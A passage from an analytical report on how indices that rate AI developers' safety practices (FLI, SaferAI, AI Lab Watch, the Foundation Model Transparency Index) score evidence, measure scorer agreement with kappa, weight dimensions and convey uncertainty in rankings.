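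Both explanations are probably partly true, but one period's scores cannot show how much each contributes. Suppose every company that answers a survey scores 60 and every company that doesn't scores 30. These scores could arise if all the companies have equally good practices, their public documents earn each of them 30, and answering adds another 30. They could also arise if the companies that answered would have earned 60 from public documents alone and their answers added nothing.

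A publisher could separate the effect of answering the survey from other differences between companies by scoring each company twice, first on public evidence alone and then with the survey answers included. FLI highlights survey answers in the material it gives reviewers, so a reader can see which evidence came from the survey, but it doesn't publish the grades reviewers would have given without those answers. Until a publisher does this, comparisons among companies that all answered are more reliable than comparisons between those that answered and those that did not.

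### Evidence that publishers share

Agreement between two indices about a company is not necessarily independent confirmation, because the indices share some indicators and evidence. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety-frameworks domain and drew on the evidence SaferAI had collected, but its own reviewers did the grading. It also uses AI Lab Watch's list of research for its indicator on technical safety research, with the addition of newer work and work from companies the list did not cover.

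Assuming every indicator within a domain counts equally, the borrowed material would affect about a fifth of FLI's total score, with one-sixth from safety frameworks and one twenty-fourth from research (author's arithmetic). Most of the index therefore has other sources, but the overlap is large in the area where readers are most likely to compare FLI with SaferAI.

Five companies appear in both publishers' ratings of safety frameworks. FLI ranks them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues rank them in the same order, except that Meta is one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. This agreement is useful evidence that the two groups judge similar material similarly, but much weaker evidence that the material captures what matters. If SaferAI's researchers had overlooked a passage in xAI's framework, FLI's reviewers could easily have overlooked it too.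 If the criteria give points for something useless, both sets of scores will include those points.

The two university studies are also related. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and Wang and colleagues say the first edition of the index inspired their method. A weakness in the shared method could therefore affect both studies.

All of these comparisons also depend heavily on what companies write about themselves, so a convincing but false account of a company's security could raise its score in several indices. The best confirmation of a good score would be evidence that the company did not write, such as outside test results or a record of incidents.

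### What disclosure laws and audits would change

California's SB 53 law now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally, according to Stelling and colleagues. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

For companies that the law requires to have a framework, having one will be weaker evidence of their attitude to safety, and its content will matter more. Fines should also make a written commitment better evidence of what a company does, since breaking it could cost money. But fines also give companies a reason to promise less, or to write that they "may consider" an action rather than that they will take it. SaferAI's ratings work against this by scoring vague wording lower than a firm promise.

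A company can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires signatories to supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The office could therefore know a great deal about a company that has published almost nothing. Without access to those documents, an index can score little more than whether the company signed, which is one of FLI's 37 indicators.

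National rules affect how reviewers interpret evidence. FLI gives its reviewers an explanation of Chinese law so that they do not judge Chinese companies only by the American and European practice of publishing voluntary policies. It says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. Whether a company took a precaution voluntarily may not matter to a customer who wants a safe product, but it matters more to someone predicting what the company would do if the rules changed.

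In its July 2026 edition, FLI listed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as state legislation in force or set to take effect. The Illinois measure is due to introduce audits from 2028. With audits, unlike disclosure, a careful company could keep its methods secret and still score higher than a careless one, because an auditor can inspect how a company protects its model weights without publishing the details.

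Whether an audit should earn a developer credit would depend on the auditor's independence. FLI found that almost no company currently gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limit the independence of outside testing. A publisher that gave credit for audits would have to find out who paid for them, as FLI's survey now does for outside testers.

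## Scoring the evidence and checking that scorers agree

If a company's safety framework says it "may consider" pausing development when a model proves dangerous, two careful readers could disagree about how much credit that deserves. One might give none because the company has promised nothing, while the other might give some because the company has at least named the option. Publishers of these comparisons face hundreds of such decisions, and their scoring procedures affect both the results and how well outsiders can judge the uncertainty in them.

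### Three scoring procedures

For the White House study, two of the four authors independently scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on each of the 30 indicators, which made 480 pairs of scores. Each scorer had to give a source and a quotation for every score. When the two differed, all four authors discussed the case and agreed on a final score. Wang and colleagues also made their criteria more specific as disagreements came up. For instance, they decided a company "empowers" its trust and safety team if it names the team and gives it adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

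A yes/no scale treats evidence that almost meets the standard the same as no evidence. Wang and colleagues accept that this loses information but argue that narrow questions leave less room for subjective judgement. Unlike the other two procedures, theirs also had two people score everything separately, which let the team count how often the scorers disagreed.

SaferAI scored each criterion on a seven-level scale from 0 to 100%, with a written description for each level. A framework gets 25% if it addresses the criterion partially and with few details, and 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps. One researcher scored three of the four dimensions (risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment) for all 12 companies, and another scored risk governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies, and the team kept revising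 until few disagreements remained.

Stelling and colleagues published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, totalling more than 100,000 words. A company that disagrees with a score can therefore see the passage it was based on and dispute the researchers' reasoning. But the reviewers started from someone else's score, which may have influenced their judgement, and SaferAI reports no agreement rate. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree and that the boundary between scores of 25% and 50% is not always sharp.

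Small disagreements of this kind could change the order at the top of SaferAI's table, where Anthropic has 34% and OpenAI 33%. SaferAI gives its 65 criteria different weights, but if they all counted equally, raising OpenAI from 25% to 50% on three of them would add 1.2 percentage points and close the gap (author's arithmetic).

The division of work at SaferAI also affects comparisons between dimensions. Anthropic scored 49% on risk governance and 26% on risk identification, but different researchers did the initial scoring, and one may have been more generous than the other. Comparisons between companies are more reliable because the same researcher initially scored all 12 on any given criterion.

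The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked its seven expert reviewers for fewer, broader judgements. Each reviewer received the evidence for the domains in their area of expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. Because FLI set no weights for the indicators within a domain, one reviewer could decide that a "may consider" clause made a whole framework worthless, while another treated it as a minor flaw. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

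This procedure lets experts consider how a company's practices fit together. FLI's reviewers could mark Meta down for undermining its own whistleblowing policy, a contradiction that a checklist that only adds points can miss. But readers can't trace a grade back to particular evidence, because they don't know how much weight each reviewer gave each indicator.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The two scorers in the White House study agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. That sounds high, but two people who answered yes or no by tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

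kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the scorers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Wang and colleagues don't report kappa, but a reader can estimate it from their published figures in three steps (author's arithmetic).

1. The companies earned 53.3% of the available points. Assume that each scorer also gave a 1 in 53.3% of cases.
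2. By chance, both would then give a 1 in 28.4% of cases (0.533 × 0.533) and both would give a 0 in 21.8% (0.467 × 0.467). Chance agreement is the sum, 50.2%.
3. Kappa is (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51.

The assumption in the first step could be wrong, because one scorer may have been stricter than the other and the 53.3% comes from the final scores, after discussion. But this makes little difference, because kappa must lie between 0.46 and 0.54 whichever scorer was stricter in each of the 117 disagreements and however the authors resolved them (author's arithmetic).

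Researchers often describe kappa with labels that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, where 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Wang and colleagues call their agreement "substantial", perhaps in the everyday sense, but it is moderate on this scale. To reach 0.61, the scorers in their White House study would have had to agree on about 387 scores, 24 more than they did (author's arithmetic). *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of posts by AI agents, reports a very similar case, in which two coders agreed 76.3% of the time on one question, and labels the kappa of 0.524 moderate.

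Kappa can mislead when almost every score is the same. Suppose two scorers each give a point to just one of 16 companies, but choose different companies. They agree on the other 14, or 87.5%, yet kappa is slightly below zero because scorers who give so few points would agree about 88% of the time by chance (author's arithmetic). For this reason, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which checks whether an AI agent follows its instructions, also reports a version of kappa that adjusts for rare codes. Ones and zeros are nearly balanced in the White House study as a whole, so the problem hardly arises there. It would matter for a single indicator such as sharing information with government, which only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied.

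Ordinary kappa is too strict for a graded scale like SaferAI's because it counts a disagreement between 25% and 50% as heavily as one between 0% and 100%. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but the result depends on how much credit it gives. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI systems on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on two. Kappa is 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with one common weighting and 0.74 with another, so the same ratings can count as moderate or substantial agreement. The raters had committed to the weighting that gives 0.74 before comparing their scores, so they could not have chosen it because it produced the highest figure.

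SaferAI could measure how well its scorers agree by scoring just a sample of items twice. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which scored how thoroughly reports on AI models cover social impacts, a second person scored a random sample of 390 items. The two scores matched exactly on 85.4% of items and were within one point on 96.2%. Rescoring a random sample of SaferAI's 780 scores would give readers at least a rough idea of how much the results depend on who did the scoring.

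### Why some scorers agree more often

The Foundation Model Transparency Index also has two people score every indicator independently, and has published an agreement rate for each of its three editions. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives the rates for the first two editions, and Wan and colleagues give the third. This report's author calculated the kappa values in the table, assuming that both scorers awarded points at the same rate as the final average.

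| Study | Scores | Disagreements | Agreement | Kappa (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.68 |
| Transparency index, 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 0.70 |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 0.78 |
| White House study | 480 | 117 | 75.6% | 0.51 |

The estimate for 2025 may be slightly high because companies' responses raised the average after the two scorers had finished. Using the average from before those responses gives 0.75, still well above the White House study's estimate.

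The type of evidence may explain the difference. In 2023 the index team searched for public information, as Wang and colleagues did, but in 2024 companies submitted reports that addressed each indicator directly. Bommasani and colleagues expected these reports to make scoring less subjective, but the agreement rate rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

The wording of the indicators is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues took theirs verbatim from the White House commitments and name ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement, along with differences in how much detail companies publish. The transparency index team writes its own indicators, with notes on what would earn the point. The index's agreement rate rose most in 2025, after the team rewrote many indicators and made some more specific. The team also scored a different group of companies that year, so the rewriting may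 not account for the whole improvement.

### Close scores in the White House study

The 117 disagreements average about seven per company, out of 30 indicators. The four highest-scoring companies are each just one indicator apart:

- OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators (83.3%).
- Anthropic satisfied 24 (80.0%).
- Google satisfied 23 (76.7%).
- Microsoft satisfied 22 (73.3%).

One judgement could therefore change the order. OpenAI earned the point for advancing privacy and Anthropic did not, but Wang and colleagues describe this indicator as exceptionally broad and ask what would count as satisfactory. If they had given Anthropic the point, it would have tied with OpenAI for first place.

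The final scores are more reliable than the initial disagreements suggest, because four people discussed each disputed case. If we assume, deliberately pessimistically, that each company had seven disputed indicators and a coin toss settled each one, a company's total would typically vary by about 1.3 indicators and the gap between two companies by about 1.9 (author's arithmetic). The second figure is nearly twice the gap between adjacent companies in the top four.

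Larger gaps would remain even in the worst case. OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators and Apple four. If all seven disputed indicators had been scored against OpenAI and all seven in Apple's favour, OpenAI would still lead by 18 to 11. So the study gives good evidence that OpenAI had documented more of its commitments than Apple, but weak evidence that it had documented more than Anthropic. These calculations assume that the disagreements were spread evenly across companies. A count for each company would show whether they were concentrated among the leaders.

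### Letting companies respond

Two scorers can agree and both be wrong. For example, if neither finds a company's policy on reporting security incidents, both will give a zero and the agreement rate will go up. The company is well placed to notice such a mistake.

Companies in the transparency index receive their draft scores before publication. In 2023, they had two weeks to contest the scores. The 2024 process took several weeks and included emails and video meetings, after which each company checked its report and approved its release. The published reports identify where a company disclosed something useful but not enough to earn the point. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues sent draft scores to all 13 companies, including the six that had not submitted reports, and gave them one week for an initial response.

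Companies' responses can affect scores about as much as the choice of scorer. In 2025 the two scorers disagreed on an average of 10.6 indicators per company (author's arithmetic), and the companies' responses added 9.7 points.

Companies that review their own scores are much more likely to report a missing point than one they received by mistake, so their review mostly corrects scores that are too low. A publisher could reduce this bias by having someone outside the companies check a sample of the points it awarded as well as those it withheld.

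### Uncertainty in FLI's grades

In FLI's July index, OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, a gap of 0.27. Whether another panel of similar experts would also have put OpenAI ahead depends on how much the reviewers differed. If all seven put OpenAI ahead by 0.27, another panel would probably do the same. But the average gap would also be 0.27 if one reviewer put OpenAI ahead by 1.89 and the other six saw no difference. FLI publishes only the averages, so readers cannot distinguish these cases.

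An example with assumed numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose all seven reviewers graded both companies in every domain, and we subtract each reviewer's total for Google DeepMind from their total for OpenAI. This cancels out any harshness a reviewer applies equally to both companies. Assume the seven differences have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 0.5, which is between one and two steps on the letter scale, since a B and a B+ are 0.3 apart.

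We estimate the uncertainty in the average difference by dividing 0.5 by the square root of seven, which gives 0.19. For a 95% margin with seven reviewers, we multiply this by 2.45 and get about 0.46. OpenAI's lead would then be 0.27 ± 0.46, so OpenAI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 ahead to 0.19 behind.

The conclusion depends on the assumed standard deviation. If the standard deviation were below about 0.29, the margin would be smaller than the gap, and the panel's preference for OpenAI would be fairly clear. Anthropic's lead of 0.65 over Google DeepMind would exceed the margin even with a standard deviation of 0.5. The calculation also treats the reviewers as a random sample of experts, although FLI chose them. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so some averages come from fewer than seven people and are probably less certain.

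Changing one reviewer's grade could reverse the order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). On the usual American scale, a D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0. If seven reviewers graded a domain and one raised Alibaba Cloud from an F to a D-, its total would rise by 0.017, putting it ahead of Z.ai (author's arithmetic).

FLI's report shows some signs of disagreement among reviewers. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others also noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies received an F for the domain, but readers cannot tell whether the reviewers were unanimous.

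### Expert discretion and confidentiality

FLI says it gives its expert reviewers discretion so that they can emphasise what they consider most critical. Fixed weights would make the grades easier to reproduce, but someone would have to choose them in advance, and they might suit some companies badly. For example, a missing policy may matter much less at a company with other strong safeguards than at one with none. FLI acknowledges that this discretion makes it harder for reviewers to be fully consistent with one another.

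Keeping individual grades confidential probably makes reviewers more candid. FLI publishes the reviewers' names, and a researcher who gives a company an F may later want access to its models or a job there, so they might soften a grade they expected to become public. Confidentiality also makes it harder for a company to pressure an individual reviewer.

Neither argument rules out publishing the grades without the reviewers' names. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up information in documents, released its individual coders' scores anonymously, so anyone can recalculate the 89.8% agreement rate and the kappa of 0.87 on its main question. With similar data from FLI, readers could calculate a margin of error for each gap between companies, or remove one reviewer at a time and see whether the ranking changes. They could also tell whether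 a low average reflects general agreement or one very harsh grade. The data would also help them compare editions, since a new panel member can change an average even if no company has changed.

Anonymous grades would not show whether the panel was right, because all seven reviewers worked from evidence that FLI had collected and could share the same blind spots.

A small panel is also hard to keep anonymous. FLI assigns domains by expertise and quotes reviewers' comments, so someone who knows the reviewers' views might guess who gave which grades. FLI could reduce this risk by publishing summary figures instead of each reviewer's grades. The most useful figures would be the number of reviewers in each domain and the standard deviation of the gap between each reviewer's grades for neighbouring companies. The spread of grades for each company separately would not be enough, because it would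 not show whether the reviewers who were harsh on OpenAI were also harsh on Google DeepMind.

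## Combining scores into totals and ranks

Even if scorers agreed on every score, a publisher would still have to decide how to combine them into a total. Stelling and colleagues use a weighted average, multiplying each score by a weight (its share of the total) and adding the results. They first combine a company's scores on the criteria into four dimension scores, giving more weight to the criteria they consider more important. Each dimension then counts for a quarter of the total.

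Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers what it does to reduce the risk, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them. Each category has a weight of 25%, so Anthropic's total is 0.25 × 26 + 0.25 × 21 + 0.25 × 41 + 0.25 × 49, or 34.25%, which SaferAI publishes as 34%. The table shows the top five companies, and the last three columns are the author's calculations.

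| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Equal weights | Without governance | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.3 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.3 | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24.3 | 19.7 | 23.0 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 20.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20.3 | 23.3 | 19.2 |

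Publishing the dimension scores lets readers check the totals. Stelling and colleagues say in their abstract that a company that copied every best provision would score 54%, but their results section gives 51%. The difference comes from risk analysis, where they put the best achievable score at 39% in one place and 28% in another. OpenAI's own score is also 28%, so that figure could be right only if no other company had scored higher than OpenAI on any criterion in that dimension. The 54% total is therefore probably correct.

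### Who comes first depends on the weights

Anthropic is 14 points ahead of OpenAI on governance and 3 ahead on treatment, but 6 behind on identification and 7 behind on analysis. With equal weights, Anthropic leads by one point overall. If governance counts for less than about 19% of the total and the other three dimensions share the rest equally, OpenAI comes first (author's arithmetic).

Giving governance a weight below 19% would be reasonable. The Future of Life Institute gives it about 17%, as one of six equally weighted domains, although it defines governance slightly differently from SaferAI. One argument for a higher weight is that, as Stelling and colleagues point out, clear roles and independent oversight can stop commercial pressure from eroding a company's other safeguards. But they also suggest that governance provisions may be easier to write because companies can draw on precedents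 from other industries. Someone who mainly wants to know whether a company has worked out the difficult, AI-specific parts could reasonably give governance less weight.

G42's rank depends on governance even more than Anthropic's does. Without governance, G42 falls from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind, which tie. It stays third as long as governance counts for at least about 14% of the total (author's arithmetic).

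Even with equal weights, a dimension on which companies differ widely affects the ranking more than one on which they score similarly. Governance scores range from 7% to 49% across the 12 companies, while analysis scores range from 5% to 28%. Rescaling the four dimensions to have the same spread before averaging them would move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic (author's arithmetic), but each company's total would then depend on which other companies were in the comparison.

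### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

An ordinary average lets a company make up for a low score in one dimension with a high score in another. That makes sense if the dimensions are separate benefits, but not if they depend on each other. For example, good safeguards against cyberattacks do little about a biological risk that the company never identified.

A geometric mean makes it harder for a high score on one dimension to make up for a low score on another. For four dimensions, it is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, and companies with uneven scores lose the most. OpenAI's scores are more even than Anthropic's, so OpenAI leads by 33.0 to 32.4 under this method.

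A geometric mean breaks down when a company scores zero on any dimension, because its total is then zero too. Four of the seven companies in Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, had 0% on planning for dangerous capabilities, so a geometric mean would have given all four a total of zero, regardless of their other results. A publisher could avoid this by requiring a minimum score in each dimension and otherwise using an ordinary average, but it would have to justify the minimum.

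### Comparisons that no weights can reverse

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. OpenAI scores higher than Meta on all four dimensions, so it comes out ahead however much each one counts. One company dominates another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. OpenAI also dominates Google DeepMind. Anthropic dominates G42 and Google DeepMind, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same published score on analysis, 21%.

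Anthropic doesn't dominate Meta, because Meta scores higher on analysis, by 27% to 21%. But if the other dimensions have equal weight, Meta overtakes Anthropic only when analysis counts for more than about 76% of the total. If every possible set of four weights is equally likely, Anthropic beats Meta in about 98% of cases but beats OpenAI in only about 57% (author's arithmetic). A reader can therefore be confident that Anthropic ranks above Meta, even without dominance, but Anthropic and OpenAI are close to a tie.

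The 12 companies form 66 pairs, and one company dominates the other in 33 of them (author's arithmetic from the rounded scores). The order of the other 33 pairs depends at least partly on the weights. xAI ranks joint eighth but doesn't dominate any company. It doesn't dominate even last-placed Cohere, because xAI scored 5% on risk treatment and Cohere scored 12%.

Dominance only removes the uncertainty about weights. A scorer's mistake could still create or hide it, particularly where two companies are a point apart.

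### Why indices put companies in different orders

Stelling and colleagues rate Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Research on company sustainability ratings offers a way to work out where such disagreements come from. Investors use these ratings, known as ESG ratings, to judge companies' environmental, social and governance performance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies and identified three sources of disagreement:

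- Scope: the agencies consider different subjects. One includes lobbying and another does not.
- Measurement: they consider the same subject but assess it differently. One judges labour practices by how many staff leave, another by how many court cases staff bring.
- Weight: they disagree about how much each subject matters.

To separate the three sources of disagreement, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and product safety. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category and then estimated the weights that would best reproduce its published ratings. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

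These shares depend partly on how broad the categories are. If two indicators had to be identical to count as the same subject, the agencies would have no subjects in common and all the disagreement would be about scope. To test this, Berg and colleagues repeated the analysis with an industry body's 26 categories and got similar results.

The indices share too few companies for anyone to estimate such percentages reliably for AI developers, but the same three questions help with Meta and Google DeepMind.

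The weight given to risk treatment can explain the one-point difference between Google DeepMind and Meta in SaferAI's ratings. Google DeepMind would lead if risk treatment counted for more than about 34% of the total and the other dimensions shared the rest equally. But weighting can't explain the gap in AI Lab Watch, where Google DeepMind has four times Meta's score. Even if SaferAI counted only risk treatment, Google DeepMind would score 27% and Meta 20% (author's arithmetic).

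Scope better explains that gap, because AI Lab Watch also covers what companies do outside their safety frameworks. On planning for dangerous capabilities, for example, Google DeepMind scored 26% and Meta 0%.

FLI's and SaferAI's measurements also differ slightly. FLI's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks but gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, the reverse of SaferAI's order. Google DeepMind also has the higher grade in each of FLI's other five domains, so no change to the domain weights would put Meta ahead in FLI's index.

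Berg and colleagues also found that agencies that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for which company and category the agency was rating. The same could happen on an expert panel such as FLI's, where a reviewer who thinks well of Anthropic could be a little generous about its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic leads five of FLI's six domains, which might reflect consistently better practices, a rater effect or some of both. FLI would need to analyse the individual grades to find out.

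Making every publisher use the same method would remove much of the disagreement, but it wouldn't make the ratings more accurate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose it for ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones. They argue that the existing ratings contain useful information despite the disagreement. Their case against a single method also applies to AI indices, which are newer, so their publishers have had less time to learn which indicators matter.

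### How closely two indices agree

Eight companies appear in both FLI's July index and the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The table ranks only these companies, from 1 to 8, on each index.

| Company | FLI, July 2026 | Transparency index, December 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | 1 |
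| xAI | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement in one number, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite orders. It uses the squares of the differences, which add up to 18 here:

rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × (8² − 1)) = 0.79

With only eight companies, this apparently strong agreement is uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.96 (author's arithmetic), so the relationship could be anything from weak to nearly perfect. DeepSeek alone accounts for half of the 18, and without it the correlation would be 0.93.

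The two indices also came out seven months apart, but the gap doesn't seem to have reduced their agreement much. The correlation is 0.71 with FLI's December 2025 edition, which did not include Mistral, and 0.75 with the July edition for the same seven companies (author's arithmetic).

Correlations between the ESG ratings that Berg and colleagues studied range from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Credit ratings have a correlation of 0.99, probably in part because agencies agree that they are predicting whether a borrower will fail to pay. The interval for the correlation between the AI indices covers the whole ESG range, so it doesn't show that they agree better than ESG ratings do. Some of the AI indices' agreement also comes from shared evidence, since companies score higher on both for publishing information about themselves.

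### Why ranks are less certain than scores

In FLI's December 2025 index, the companies ranked fourth to eighth all scored between 0.98 and 1.17, so an extra 0.2 would have moved Alibaba Cloud from last place to fourth. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.36 and would have stayed first even if its score had been 0.2 lower (author's arithmetic from the Future of Life Institute's scores).

A small scoring error is much more likely to change the ranking when companies' scores are close together. A company's rank also depends on errors in other companies' scores. Alibaba Cloud could rank higher because reviewers scored DeepSeek too harshly, even if they scored Alibaba Cloud correctly.

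Statisticians have studied this problem in league tables of schools and hospitals. Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued in *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996) that such tables should show how uncertain each position is, because many institutions cannot be reliably separated. Later methods calculate a range of plausible ranks for each institution. One, published by Klein, Wright and Wieczorek in 2020, uses margins of error to count how many others are clearly above an institution and how many are clearly below, so its rank could be anywhere between those two groups.

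We can apply a simplified version to FLI's July scores by counting one company as clearly ahead of another only if the gap between their scores exceeds 0.46, the margin assumed in the section on scoring.

| Company | Score | Published rank | Plausible ranks (author's arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
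| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 4 to 8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 6 | 4 to 8 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 5 to 9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 5 to 9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 7 to 9 |

Every company has the same assumed margin, but Google DeepMind has only two plausible ranks while xAI has five. The top three are clearly ahead of the other six, but the order of the bottom five is mostly unclear. With a margin of 0.2, the first four ranks would be certain and only the order below them would be in doubt.

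Even these ranges are somewhat too narrow. Nine companies form 36 pairs, and a 95% margin allows a false difference in about one pair in 20, so one or two pairs would appear clearly different by chance even if all nine companies were equally good. Klein, Wright and Wieczorek use wider margins so that all the ranges are likely to be right at once.

### The dispute over AI Lab Watch's percentages

Some critics of these comparisons object to publishing totals at all. When Stein-Perlman announced the new version of AI Lab Watch in May 2025, he said he didn't "feel great about the numbers". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the website had so many numbers in that case, objecting that its design drew more attention to the scores than to the information behind them.

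Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute. He thought they conveyed information that a more cautious presentation would lose, and he didn't know how to make them less prominent without losing their value. Oliver Habryka, who had worked on the site's design, added that the numbers helped readers navigate what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. Readers could start with the categories where companies differed most, or where a score was unusually high or low.

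Another commenter, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown by company but called it silly to base a score on guesswork. When other readers disagreed, he asked what a score such as 37% would mean.

A score of 37% can be read as the share of available credit a company earned on Stein-Perlman's list of desirable actions, with the criteria and categories weighted by how important he thought they were at the time. It does not mean that the company is 37% safe or has a 37% chance of avoiding a disaster. A company with 20% is also not necessarily four times as safe as one with 5%, because the actions on the list may reduce risk by very different amounts.

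A company's percentage also depends on how demanding the list of indicators is. If the White House study had included ten more indicators that no company met, OpenAI would have scored 63% instead of 83%, and it would still have come first (author's arithmetic). So comparing two companies on one list is more informative than comparing one company's percentages on two lists.

SaferAI partly answers Lindström's question by describing each level in writing. But each description applies to a single criterion, and a total of 25% could come from weak coverage of every criterion or from good coverage of some and no coverage of the rest.

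The scores help people find the important differences, as Habryka said, but they can do that without being combined into a single percentage. The total is harder to defend because it is the figure that depends most on the author's weights and the one people are most likely to repeat without the explanation.

### Ranks, grades, bands and plain tables

Publishers can report the same evidence in several ways, each of which leaves something out.

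Ranks are easy to remember but don't show how far apart companies' scores are. In FLI's July index, Meta was fourth, Z.ai fifth and Alibaba Cloud sixth. Meta scored 0.44 higher than Z.ai, which scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud.

A letter grade can show whether even the top-ranked company has good safety practices, provided the letters refer to a fixed standard, as FLI's do. But letters can exaggerate small differences near a grade boundary. FLI appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, since this rule fits all 17 total scores in its last two editions (author's inference). OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, because a C+ starts at 2.3. Anthropic got a C+ for a score of 2.66, although that is closer to a B- (2.7).

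Bands group companies that the evidence cannot reliably separate. FLI's July scores suggest three bands, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top, Meta in the middle and the other five at the bottom. With bands, readers are less likely to make too much of Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud. But the boundary between Meta and Z.ai is itself uncertain under the margin assumed above. Bands also hide real differences within a group. The bottom band would include both Z.ai, which has a C- for current harms, and Mistral, which has an F.

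A plain table shows what each company has done or promised, without scores. METR takes a similar approach in its survey of the common elements of safety frameworks, such as when companies test their models and how they oversee their own compliance. METR notes that Cohere's framework emphasises risks in particular areas of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. This helps explain why Cohere came last in SaferAI's ratings, which are about catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere's framework also explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of AI systems copying themselves, on the grounds that the research on them is still immature. Readers who saw only Cohere's score of 8% would not learn this reason and so could not judge whether to accept it.

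The drawback of plain tables is their length. Few people will read SaferAI's 100,000 words of explanation before choosing a supplier or writing a news story. Someone who reads only part of it will still form an overall impression, using weights that nobody else can check.

Publishers can use more than one format. A customer mostly needs the scores on subjects that affect its own use, while a journalist may want a short summary, and bands are less likely to mislead there than ranks. A publisher could put the bands first, followed by the component scores and their evidence. It could also let readers change the weights on its website and see which companies change places. With SaferAI's scores, lowering the governance weight from 25% to 15% would move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic and leave G42 third.

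## Comparing groups of developers when there are only a dozen

Publishers also use these scores to compare kinds of developers, but the groups are small. Wan and colleagues found that the five developers of open models in their sample, whose weights anyone can download, are more transparent than developers of closed ones. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum score higher on the White House commitments than other signatories. The Future of Life Institute contrasted Europe's strict AI rules with the poor result of a single company, Europe's leading developer.

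### What a small sample means here

If two pollsters each question 1,000 voters, they will get slightly different answers because they happen to reach different people. The difference between a sample's result and the result for the whole population is sampling error. A pollster who questioned every voter would have no sampling error, although some voters might still misreport their views.

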